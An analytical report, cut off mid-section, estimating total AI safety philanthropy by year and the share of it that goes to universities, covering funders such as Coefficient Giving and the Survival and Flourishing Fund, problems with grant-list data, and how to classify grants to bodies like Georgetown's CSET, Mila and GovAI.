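# How much AI safety philanthropy goes to universities, and how concentrated it is

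## What is being measured, and who gives the money

AI safety philanthropy is private charitable funding for work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. It goes to independent research organisations, policy institutes, training programmes and universities. Funders publish most of their grants individually, but there appears to be no yearly series showing how much goes to universities. It is therefore unclear what share of the money universities receive, and which universities receive it.

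Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, lists its public grants in its *Grants Database*. In a small sample, the twenty newest rows through June 2025, nine grants carry the topic "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and total $12.3 million. Three of the nine went to universities: $2,587,634 to the University of California, Berkeley, $1,650,000 to the University of Texas at Austin, and $584,108 to Carnegie Mellon. These three grants add up to $4.8 million, or 39% of the $12.3 million.

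The same twenty rows include four more grants, under the separate heading "Global Catastrophic Risks", that fund training for work on AI or on existential risk more broadly. One is $25,649,888 for BlueDot Impact, a charity that runs AI safety courses. Only one of the four, $244,728 for the University of Chicago, went to a university. Including these four grants more than triples the total, mostly because of the BlueDot grant, while the university money barely increases, so the universities' share drops to 13 cents of each dollar (arithmetic, same rows). Twenty rows are far too few for an estimate, but they show that the share depends heavily on which grants are counted.

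### What counts as AI safety philanthropy

The most workable definition of AI safety philanthropy is the one funders use. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a listing for grant applicants, gives the fund's scope as technical research on making AI systems trustworthy and controllable, work on governance and policy, and "capacity building", which in practice means courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field. The AI fund that the charity EA Funds launched in 2026 has nearly the same scope, with forecasting added. Training grants, including the one to BlueDot, therefore belong in the total, whatever heading a database puts them under.

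This report excludes government grants and companies' spending on research. A single researcher can have several kinds of funding. In 2016 Coefficient Giving made a grant to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* lists his other sources. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, about $280,000 from DARPA (the research agency of the US Department of Defense) and about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, for $7 million to $10 million. Of these other sources, this report counts only the Future of Life Institute's money as AI safety philanthropy. The Leverhulme Trust is a private charity, but this report leaves it out because it funds research in every subject and has no AI safety programme whose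 total could serve as a denominator.

This report excludes some company grants that resemble philanthropy. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on making AI systems do what people intend. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the UK AI Security Institute set up the fund and that the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* describes the institute as a government research organisation. The research is clearly AI safety, but we exclude the grant because the giver is a company and a government body runs the selection. We also exclude OpenAI's $1 million for 14 projects at universities and other institutions, because it is company money and is not for AI safety. The Korean project among them, for example,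 will use AI to study how well the National Assembly oversees the government, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026).

A much wider field of giving concerns AI but not its dangers, and a careless count could easily include it. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among those who fund research into whether advanced systems could threaten humanity. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund disease research that uses AI, and Jensen and Lori Huang donate computing capacity to scientists and universities. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million from the OpenAI Foundation for nonprofits and universities, all of it for health datasets.

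The count also excludes giving for AI ethics (work on bias, privacy or fair treatment) unless the funder classifies it as AI safety. This boundary is less clear than the others. A study of whether language models deceive their users could be classified as either, so whether it is counted depends on the funder's label rather than its content.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It investigates and recommends grants but generally does not pay them. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* lists the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust among the organizations that pay the grants. Most of the money comes from Tuna and Moskovitz, but a growing part comes from other donors. Coefficient Giving (2025)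 put that part at over $100 million in 2024, across all causes, and at more than double that in 2025. The grant lists of Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures therefore overlap but are not identical.

The other funders are smaller, and differ a good deal in whom they pay:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grant rounds since 2019, mostly with Tallinn's money and mostly for nonprofits that work on extinction risks.
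- The Long-Term Future Fund, a part of EA Funds, made small grants to individuals and new projects. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, for just under $35 million in all. In 2026 it announced that the fund was closing and that a Transformative AI Fund would follow, with about $1 million to start.
- The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants. It was early to fund academics, Russell among them.
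- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has an AI safety programme for academic researchers, next to much larger giving for AI in science.
- Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and also runs funds of its own.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, became a large donor only in 2026. In 2024 it paid out about $7.6 million, including $950,000 to Berkeley for research on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it paid out about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Observer reports that $40.5 million in grants went to 208 nonprofits that year under an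 initiative for community organisations, which leaves almost nothing for AI safety.

The sums for 2026 are much larger, but it is hard to say how much of the money is for safety. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced at least $1 billion over a year for all its programmes, listing disease research first. The relevant programme is AI Resilience. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Only the last of these clearly fits the definition. In the autumn of 2026 the foundation's homepage still linked to Zaremba's essay as the latest on the programme, and without a list of recipients nobody outside the foundation can work out how much goes to universities.

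Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between AI systems, has also grown. More donors may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, so it should not be included in a count of grants.

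### What a grant entry contains

The 2016 grant to Russell is a good example because it is early, large and unusually well documented. It paid for the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The top of the grant page lists the focus area (Potential Risks from Advanced AI), the recipient (University of California, Berkeley), the amount ($5,555,550) and the award date (August 2016). The purpose and the term ("over five years") follow in prose.

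Most later entries come with much less information. Coefficient Giving wrote a summary page for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025 and then stopped, as its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains. The Good Ventures list has five columns: grant, organisation, topic, date and amount. It therefore omits the term of the $2,587,634 grant that Berkeley received in May 2025, which the grant's summary page gives as three years. Each entry in the EA Funds database consists of the fund, a project summary, the grantee and the payout, according to EA Funds' announcement of the database.

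Even the CHAI page gives only plans and forecasts, with no record of what the centre spent in any year. Russell thought that the centre, if fully funded, could use $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Coefficient Giving estimated a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field. The page also does not show how the money was divided. Four of the seven collaborators it names worked at Cornell and the University of Michigan, but it lists Berkeley as the only recipient, so a count by university has to assign the whole sum to Berkeley.

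Overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, is missing too. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* currently limits universities' indirect costs to 10% of direct costs, so at most one eleventh of a grant can go to overhead. If the same cap applied in 2016, that works out to at most $505,050 of the CHAI grant. The same document requires recipients of restricted grants to return any money they haven't used by the end of the grant, unless they get an extension, so a published amount is closer to a maximum than to a record of spending.

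Published amounts can also change. CHAI later received a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, and Open Philanthropy notes on the grant's page that it updated the figure in April 2024. A smaller supplement of $200,000 over two years has its own page. Anyone who adds up a list of such grants needs to say when they read it.

Some grants are never published. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gives the reasons: danger to grantees in some countries, the risk that opponents could use the information against work on contentious political issues, and requests for privacy. Coefficient Giving says it lists the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, and sometimes combines similar ones into a single entry. It does not say how much the missing grants are worth. Since 2023 it has also left out the names of most individual recipients, which makes it hard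 to identify professors or doctoral students who received money personally.

The opposite error is to count a grant twice. Good Ventures also lists the CHAI grant, for the same amount, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) posted its own notice on 29 August of that year. Merging the two funders' lists without removing duplicates would credit Berkeley with $11.1 million instead of $5.6 million (own calculation).

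Better formats for grant data include details that the Good Ventures list lacks. In *Share your grants data*, Candid, a US organisation that collects grant records, requires funders to mark each amount as paid or merely authorised, and recommends adding the duration. The British 360Giving data standard has fields for planned dates and a code for money that the recipient will pass on to others.

### Which year a grant belongs to

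A five-year grant can go into a yearly table in two ways. Award-year counting books all of it in the year of the award. The alternative is to spread it over its term. For the CHAI grant, with an even spread over sixty months from September 2016, the results look like this (arithmetic; the starting month is an assumption):

| Year | Award-year counting | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5,555,550 | $370,370 |
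| 2017 to 2020, each year | $0 | $1,111,110 |
| 2021 | $0 | $740,740 |

Neither column shows what Berkeley spent each year. Spreading the grant evenly ignores Russell's expectation that costs would rise over time. Counting the whole grant in the year it was awarded, as the first column does, produces a jump in 2016 and then five empty years, although the grant ran into 2021. A reader who saw only that column might conclude that donors had lost interest in universities in 2017.

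Award-year counting is still the better choice here because the question is how much donors decide to give, and they decide when they make the award. It is also the only method that works for the whole period, since the summaries that stated each grant's term stop in mid-2025. Candid likewise asks funders who report authorised amounts to enter the full sum, including what they will pay in later years. However, a single large award can dominate a year, so averages over several years are more reliable than any one year's total.

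Grants are not always paid in the year they are awarded. Coefficient Giving reports that its median wait between formal approval and payment in 2024 was 50 days for American universities, 76 for universities abroad and 22 for other American nonprofits. Universities will therefore have received many late-year grants the following year. The gap can be much wider with a new donor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (December 2026) that the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments within eight months and paid out hundreds of millions.

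The first step is to find total AI safety philanthropy, which is needed to calculate the universities' share. The second is to set rules for what counts as university money, including how to treat pass-through grants, which go to an outside body that spends them on university researchers. Those rules are needed before counting Coefficient Giving's grants year by year and adding the other funders, whose records are thinner. The last step is to measure how much of the university money goes to a handful of universities.

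## How much AI safety philanthropy there is in all

There is no official total for AI safety philanthropy. The figures come from a few independent counts and from funders' own statements, and those for the same year can differ by a factor of two or more. This matters because, for a given amount of university funding, doubling the total halves the universities' share.

### Estimates for the early years

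The oldest count is *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. CEA added up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on existential risk from machine superintelligence. If an organisation also did other work, CEA estimated how much of its budget was relevant. The total was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and CEA forecast $9.09 million for 2017. A chart on the same page puts 2017 at $10.5 million, partly because it includes a guess for one charity that the main table leaves open.

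These totals include company spending. CEA guessed how many researchers at Google DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI worked on safety, and multiplied by roughly $300,000 per researcher to get $1.6 million for 2016 and $2.1 million for 2017. Subtracting those amounts leaves $4.96 million for 2016 and $6.99 million for 2017.

Where it could, CEA also counted money in the year the work was done, not the year the grant was announced. For example, it assumed that the Future of Life Institute's grantees, who received their awards in 2015, spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. This makes its figures hard to compare with totals that count grants in the year they were awarded. Coefficient Giving's 2016 award for CHAI is larger than CEA's whole non-company total for that year, but CEA's data table lists only $50,000 for CHAI in 2016 and $500,000 in 2017.

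The next estimate is about four times higher. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives $40 million a year for AI, a tenth of all the giving it counted. 80,000 Hours describes its figures as extremely rough. It averaged Coefficient Giving's public grants over 2017 to 2019, because large multi-year awards make single years misleading. It then guessed that all other donors to long-term causes and to the effective altruism movement itself gave $30 million a year, and divided that sum among the causes based on its impressions.

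Most of the $40 million is a three-year average of awards, although people usually quote it as spending in 2019. Much of the gap between it and CEA's forecast for 2017 exists because 80,000 Hours counted each multi-year grant in full, while CEA counted only what organisations would spend that year. The estimate also excludes donors who do not give "under the banner of effective altruism", a boundary that 80,000 Hours calls very vague.

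The philosopher Toby Ord put 2020 spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million in his book *The Precipice*, according to Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

### McAleese's count from grant databases

McAleese's count is the most detailed independent one. He took the public grant lists of Coefficient Giving and several smaller funders, selected the grants for reducing risks from advanced AI, and added them up by year. He left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. His main chart also leaves out most academic grants, individual donations and smaller funds, so he thinks it is probably an underestimate. He last updated the post in January 2025.

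According to McAleese, Coefficient Giving spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million. These add up to about $80 million. The Long-Term Future Fund figure is an estimate that assumes two thirds of the fund's $6.67 million in grants concerned AI.

For 2024 he drew up a table that comes to $111.2 million. Not all of it is philanthropy in the sense used here:

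| Source of the money | McAleese's figure for 2024 | Philanthropy? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $63.6 million | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | Yes |
| National Science Foundation, safe learning systems | $10 million | No, mostly public money |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million | No, company money |
| Future of Life Institute | $5 million | Yes |
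| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Fund | $3 million | Doubtful |
| Manifund, a crowdfunding platform | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Other | $1 million | Unclear |

Excluding the National Science Foundation and OpenAI leaves $91.3 million. The AI Safety Fund should probably be excluded too, because it was announced by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That leaves $88.3 million.

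The National Science Foundation programme was to spend $20 million over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Coefficient Giving, or $2.5 million a year if split evenly. Removing the programme's whole row is right if Coefficient Giving's list already includes the $5 million as a grant to the foundation. If it doesn't, the 2024 total should be $2.5 million higher.

The table's figures also vary in quality. McAleese's figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the AI part of a published $19.86 million round. He estimated the Future of Life Institute's $5 million from its announced programmes because the institute had not yet published a summary for the year.

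McAleese's post includes some large sums that did not come from regular funders. The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded until its bankruptcy in November 2022, gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year. McAleese left out its later grants because many recipients had to return them, and he warns that even the $32 million may be too high. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave $15.6 million in cryptocurrency to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute received $665 million in cryptocurrency the same year. He left that donation out of his chart, which was right for a count of grants, because the institute could give the money away over many years and had not yet done so.

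### Why totals for the same funder disagree

Coefficient Giving is most of the total, so most of the uncertainty is about Coefficient Giving. For 2024 there are at least four figures:

- roughly $50 million, for technical AI safety research projects only, from Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*;
- $63.6 million, from McAleese's reading of the public list in January 2025;
- about $86 million, from adding up a later, unofficial copy of the funder's AI grant list, with only grants above about $190,000 (arithmetic);
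- $168 million, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", roughly the same thing as capacity building.

For 2023, the later copy totals about $70 million, compared with McAleese's $46 million. The later copy is more than $20 million higher in both years, even though it lacks the small grants.

Late publication alone could explain this. Coefficient Giving usually lists grants a few months late, and it sometimes waits longer so that the grantee can announce the grant first. A reader in January 2025 would therefore have missed many grants from the autumn of 2024. If the funder had spread its $86 million evenly over the year and the last quarter was missing, the list would have shown three quarters of the total, or $64.5 million, which is very close to what McAleese found. Matching his 2023 figure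 in the same way requires about four missing months, which gives $46.7 million. He probably read the 2023 figures around the turn of the year, since nearby sentences in his post still describe the Long-Term Future Fund's 2024 budget as a plan. The estimates fit his figures well, but proving the explanation would take dated copies of the list from both times.

Revisions to grant amounts explain much less of the $24 million gap. McAleese gives CHAI's 2021 renewal as $11 million, and the corrected figure is $11,955,246. Even if he had rounded up from $10.5 million, the revision would be under $1.5 million, and this is one of the largest grants to any university. Many corrections of that size, all upward, would be needed to account for the gap.

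Leaving out the small grants also barely changes a yearly sum, although it could remove a noticeable number of small university grants. McAleese found that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants totaled about $336 million up to the time he wrote, with an average of $1.67 million and a median of about $257,000. That implies about 200 grants, of which fewer than half were under $190,000. Together, those smaller grants could not have exceeded about $19 million, or 6% of the total.

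The $168 million figure is probably higher than the $86 million one mainly because it covers more kinds of grants. It includes fieldbuilding, while a list restricted to "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" leaves out training grants filed under other headings, such as BlueDot Impact's in the Good Ventures database.

Some of the difference must also be money from other donors. In the 2025 report, Berger says the database generally left out grants that Coefficient Giving advised on but Good Ventures did not pay for. Berger estimates that other donors provided about 15% of all funds raised or directed in 2024. If their share was the same for AI, they gave about $25 million of the $168 million. Their share for AI may well have been different, since one large pooled fund that year was for lead poisoning.

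On the other hand, the $168 million may leave out grants for AI governance. Coefficient Giving has a long-standing programme on governance and policy, but its description of the figure does not mention AI governance. If it counted that programme separately, the full total for 2024 was higher.

Only about 30% of the $168 million, or roughly $50 million, was for technical research. Berger thinks the funder had been too slow to expand this part, and blames difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the returns on earlier grants. About $25 million went to projects that measure what AI agents can do, but it is unclear from Berger's wording whether this is part of the $50 million.

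### What unpublished grants can do to a trend

Late and unpublished grants matter enough to have changed the conclusion of one analysis. Rubens's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined the grant lists of Coefficient Giving, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, converted all amounts to 2025 dollars, and scaled up the figures for the unfinished year. For example, GiveWell's list looked complete to the end of June, so Rubens doubled its first-half total. He initially concluded that effective altruist grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022.

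Commenters then pointed Rubens to more data. One suggested that Coefficient Giving's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Rubens raised the 2024 and 2025 figures to allow for grants that the funder had not yet published or never would, and added Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, another organisation that advises donors. The revised figures no longer showed the decline, and he withdrew some of his earlier observations.

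As he acknowledges, his correction made the newest years no longer comparable with the older ones, because only the newest include unpublished money. Comparing the $168 million for 2024 with McAleese's $46 million for 2023 has the same problem, and makes it look as though giving more than tripled in a year. The later copy of the list, which uses one method for both years, shows an increase of about 23%, from $70 million to $86 million (arithmetic).

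Rubens's totals cover all the causes that effective altruists support, including global health and animal welfare. In a reply to a commenter, he reported that over roughly five years AI funding had grown while funding for other long-term causes stayed about level. He based this on a quick look at Coefficient Giving's grants only, so it does not give a total for AI across all funders.

Two websites launched since then save some of this labour by making grants easier to look up. One uses a script to update the major funders' public grant data. The other tracks $2.8 billion of AI safety funding back to 2003, and includes rough estimates of amounts that funders do not report. Neither can recover information that funders keep private.

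### Money that passes through two funds

Funders also give to each other, so adding up their grant lists counts that money twice. In 2023, Coefficient Giving gave $3.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund. If the fund had granted all of it to AI safety researchers that year, the total would include the $3.1 million once as Coefficient Giving's grant to the fund and again as the fund's grants to researchers.

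McAleese avoids double counting by subtracting Coefficient Giving's grants to the fund from Coefficient Giving's total and keeping the fund's own grants. The alternative is to subtract the money from the smaller fund's total. Both methods give nearly the same combined total, unless the smaller fund spends the money a year later or on another cause. But McAleese's method makes Coefficient Giving's own total smaller than what it decided to give, which slightly raises the share of that total going to universities.

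Removing duplicates can also discard money that should be counted. An earlier researcher dropped every GiveWell grant that listed Coefficient Giving as a donor. Rubens objected that many of those grants had several donors, so this also discarded the other donors' money. He checked more of the overlaps by hand and removed the duplicates from Coefficient Giving's grants instead.

Advisers' totals can also overlap with donors' totals. Longview Philanthropy reports money that it "directed", which can include gifts that a donor pays straight to a charity. If the donor, or a fund the donor uses, also reports such a gift, it is counted twice. The published figures are not detailed enough to check whether this happens.

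### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving has published figures for the same portfolio in consecutive years, which are better evidence than any outside count. It committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, more than double the $168 million of 2024, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

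A few very large awards account for part of the rise. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment research, which is more than McAleese counted from all funders combined in 2024. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Because awards are counted in the year they are made, the 2026 total will be larger than what the organisations spend that year.

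Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. AI work at $351 million would be at most about 35% of that total, which makes the figure plausible for a funder that also supports global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity.

An unofficial digest of AI safety funders, compiled in the summer of 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving at $400 million in 226 grants. That total combines the public entries of two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and another for global catastrophic risk opportunities. The second fund also covers areas other than AI, which may be why the total is above the funder's own figure of $351 million. The two figures are still close enough to suggest that most of the 2025 grants missing from the database during that year were published by the following summer, rather than never published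 at all.

For the other funders the digest mixes reported figures with guesses. The most important are these:

- It gives Longview over $60 million for 2025, from a post by a staff member. Longview Philanthropy itself reported over $50 million directed in 2025, but for nuclear and other catastrophic risks as well as AI. The digest's $350 million for 2026 is a guess: its author took the rise in a running total on Longview's website from January to June and doubled it.
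- The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million for 2025 is close to the published result. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, counted $34.33 million, of which 86% went to AI, or about $29.5 million (arithmetic). The $30 million for 2026 is simply the middle of the fund's announced range of $20 million to $40 million.
- The OpenAI Foundation has $0 for 2025 and $250 million for 2026. The second number is the author's guess, starting from the $130 million in announced grants.
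- Macroscopic Ventures has $30 million for 2025 and $100 million for 2026. The latter is a plan from a job advertisement, and the organisation also gives to other causes.
- Schmidt Sciences has $10 million for 2025, from its own announcement, and an estimated $20 million for 2026.

Several smaller entries are also guesses. The author estimated one fund's annual figure by dividing $30 million raised over three years by three. The author entered $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, less than it had paid out in the past, and noted that the fund had not published a payout report for a long time.

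The digest's 2025 column adds up to $554 million. A stricter sum counts only Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million, the AI part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and the $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, and comes to about $391 million. The true figure for 2025 is probably between the two, unless Coefficient Giving made large governance grants that its own total leaves out. The digest's 2026 column adds up to about $1.8 billion, but it includes too many forecasts to use as a denominator.

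### Whether anyone has counted by type of recipient

Most of these analyses divide philanthropic grants by funder or by cause, and an analysis of technical safety grants from 2024 divides them by research topic. None divides them by type of recipient, so calculating the share that goes to universities requires going back to the individual grants.

CEA comes closest to measuring the university share, since it divides spending on technical safety research into academic, industry and nonprofit. The academic part was $1.22 million of $4.66 million in 2016, or 26%. CEA's data table labels the other programmes in the same way, and adding up all the academic lines gives about $2.9 million of that year's $6.56 million, or 44%. Excluding companies' spending from the total would raise the share to 58%. These percentages cover spending from any source, not only philanthropy, and "academic" is a looser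 category than universities as legal recipients. CEA's figures end with a forecast for 2017.

McAleese estimates "the financial contribution of academia to AI safety" at about $1 million a year, with a range from $220,000 to $64 million. This is money that academia adds from sources such as government grants, so the estimate does not measure how much philanthropists give to universities. He believes that most of the academic safety groups he names, including CHAI, depend on funders like Coefficient Giving.

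### Which totals to use

Data on university grants comes from public lists, so a university share for one funder should use the total from the same list, with the same headings and minimum grant size. For example, a hypothetical $10 million in university grants in 2024 would be 12% of the $86 million on the later copy of Coefficient Giving's list, but 6% of the $168 million that the funder reports. The lower percentage would be correct only if none of the remaining $82 million went to universities, which nobody outside the funder can check.

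Funders' own statements, where they exist, are better for estimating the size of the whole field. In the table, the upper figure for 2023 uses the later list's $70 million for Coefficient Giving instead of McAleese's $46 million. The upper figure for 2024 uses the funder's $168 million instead of his $63.6 million, and still leaves out Longview and Macroscopic Ventures. All the ranges are calculated from sources read up to early October 2026. "Firm" means the funder itself reported the amount for a completed year.

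| Year | All funders | Standing | Coefficient Giving's own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5 million (spending, without companies) | Rough | None found |
| 2017 | $7 million (forecast spending, without companies) or about $40 million (average awards) | Rough | None found |
| 2018 | About $40 million (average awards) | Rough | None found |
| 2019 | About $40 million (average awards) | Rough | None found |
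| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Rough | None found |
| 2021 | No usable total | Unknown | None found |
| 2022 | No usable total; about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund alone | Unknown | None found |
| 2023 | $80 million to $104 million | Rough | None found |
| 2024 | $88 million to $193 million | Rough | $168 million (firm) |
| 2025 | $391 million to $554 million | Rough | $351 million (firm) |
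| 2026 | No usable total yet | Unknown | Over $1 billion (rough, forecast) |

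## Deciding which grants count as university money

In January 2019 Coefficient Giving awarded Georgetown University $55 million to start a policy research centre. Its other AI safety grants that year came to about $8 million. This total is calculated from an unofficial copy of its grant list, read up to early October 2026, and includes only grants above about $190,000. If the Georgetown grant counts as university money, universities got almost all of this money in 2019. Excluding it, they got between a sixth and a little over half of the rest, depending on how one treats PhD fellowships and grants that reach university researchers through another organisation.

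Each of these choices is defensible, so the yearly figures need more than one definition:

- Narrow: the legal recipient is a university or an institute inside one. The Georgetown centre does not count.
- Middle: the narrow definition plus PhD fellowships, grants to academics by name, and pass-through grants.
- Wide: the middle definition plus the Georgetown centre.

Placing a particular grant still takes judgement, and a few of the decisions move millions of dollars.

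### The Georgetown policy centre

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank that advises policymakers on how new technologies, mainly AI, affect security. The 2019 grant was for five years. Coefficient Giving added $8 million in January 2021, according to Good Ventures, and $38,920,000 over three years that August, according to Open Philanthropy. The three awards total $101.9 million, roughly as much as all the other university grants on the unofficial list combined. CSET announced the 2021 increase as $42 million, about $3 million more than the August award, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

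Georgetown was the legal recipient in 2019, and the two later grants reached CSET through the university, so on a purely legal test all three are university money. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the university as the organisation for the 2019 grant, but Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the centre. Searching Coefficient Giving's organisation names for "university" would therefore miss the largest university grant on the list.

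It is harder to settle whether CSET does AI safety work. Coefficient Giving puts the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and argues that if AI keeps progressing quickly, governments will face more demands to act, and the details of their response could greatly affect the risks. It says national security and foreign policy officials often concentrate on staying technologically ahead of other countries, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could increase the chance of an arms race or of a first strike by a country that fears losing its weapons. Coefficient Giving hoped that well-informed officials would take these dangers more seriously. This is an argument about AI safety, and the funder's AI programme covers governance and policy work.

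On the other hand, a good deal of CSET's work has little to do with those dangers. Its goals in 2019 were to assess technology developments around the world, write briefings for policymakers, and prepare staff and students for policy jobs. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, which records a $275,000 grant in October 2024, lists CSET's subjects as including the future of work, military uses of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology and geopolitical competition. A study of AI and jobs would not normally count as AI safety if another organisation did it. There appears to be no published breakdown of CSET's spending by subject, so the safety part can't be counted separately.

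Coefficient Giving itself thought the grant might come too early for anyone to give useful advice on advanced AI, and it worried that CSET could attract premature regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. Even if these concerns proved right, the grant would still count as AI safety funding because that was its purpose.

CSET therefore belongs in the total for AI safety philanthropy. The better reason to leave it out of a university count is that it is not much like the rest of a university. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had previously run the US intelligence community's research agency. By 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Its own fellows and analysts do most of its research, and it depends on organisations outside Georgetown for funding. People who ask how much donors give to universities usually want to know about professors,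 laboratories and doctoral students, and CSET's budget is a poor measure of funding for those. There is some overlap, since one founding fellow taught at Georgetown and the 2021 money was expected to create more research opportunities for students.

CSET also passes some money on to other organisations. CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* describes a programme that funds outside technical projects on subjects such as the reliability of general-purpose AI systems and the security of AI models. Of the nine projects it lists, two are at Stanford, one each is at Princeton, New York University and Berkeley, and four are at nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety and the Python Software Foundation. Leaving out CSET therefore also leaves out some research at other universities, but CSET gives no amounts for these projects. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)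 also lists CSET among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, so some money that a grant list records under Georgetown may end up outside universities.

Excluding every university policy centre would be more consistent than excluding only CSET, but it would also remove grants that few people would want to leave out. Open Philanthropy lists $5,423,018 for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and $3.6 million for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on AI trends and their effects. The narrow definition includes both of these and excludes CSET mainly because of its size. CSET's three awards total almost 19 times the Oxford grant.

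### Institutes with names of their own

The organisation column in Coefficient Giving's list sometimes names an institute rather than the university it belongs to. For example, the list shows the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity, as a separate organisation, although it was part of Oxford until it closed in 2024. Going by the column is quick and easy for others to repeat, but it would treat research by Oxford employees as work done outside the university. The narrow definition goes by legal status instead and counts grants to the institute as grants to Oxford.

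Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, is harder to classify. It grew out of a laboratory at the Université de Montréal and is now a legally separate nonprofit, but its professors kept their university posts and its research is academic in almost every other sense. Grants to Mila therefore count under the middle definition, but they count under the narrow one only if the funder's page shows that a university was the recipient.

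An institute's grants can also change category when it joins or leaves a university. In 2019 Open Philanthropy described the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as part of Oxford. GovAI later became an independent nonprofit, and in February 2025 it received two grants worth $3,436,820 in all (arithmetic). If it had stayed at Oxford, those grants would count as university money, even with the same researchers doing the same work. Moves like this can account for part of any change in the university share over time, even if what donors want to fund stays the same.

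Some universities also have separate charities to collect donations abroad. Open Philanthropy lists $517,693 for a data science benchmark under Cambridge in America, the American fundraising arm of the University of Cambridge. Because the charity is the legal recipient, this is a pass-through grant and counts only in the middle and wide definitions. It would also be reasonable to treat the charity and the university as one, since the charity exists to support Cambridge.

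### Grants that pass through another organisation

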